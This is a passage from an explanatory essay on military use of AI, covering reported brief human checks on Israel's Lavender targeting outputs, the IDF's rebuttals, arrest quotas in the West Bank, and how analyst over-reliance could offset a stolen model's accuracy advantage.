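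At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the checks would have taken about 18,500 hours, or a month's work for roughly 115 people. Half an hour might still have been too little to establish who held a phone, but an army at war could have found the staff. Another officer defended the short checks by saying that a low-ranking militant wasn't worth an analyst's time.

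The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch cites a 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Officers may also have skipped the independent checks that the rules require.

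The Israeli sources who described arrests in the West Bank worried more about the number of arrests than about the accuracy of the language models. One told +972 Magazine that a commander sometimes wanted 100 arrests a month in his area. With a target like that, a more accurate model would change which people the army detained, but not how many. The army replied that professionals supervise its use of such tools in a rigorous process, to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

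Over-reliance could also cancel out a stolen model's advantage. Human Rights Watch cites research showing that people can keep trusting an automated system even when other information contradicts it. Suppose a domestic model gets 10% of its reports wrong and analysts, who see mistakes every day, catch half of them, leaving 5% wrong. If a stolen model gets only 6% wrong but its analysts grow careless and catch a tenth of the errors, 5.4% stay wrong. Chinese analysts might instead check an American model more carefully because they distrust it. A service could measure how carefully its analysts check by slipping reports with known errors into their queues and counting how many they approve.
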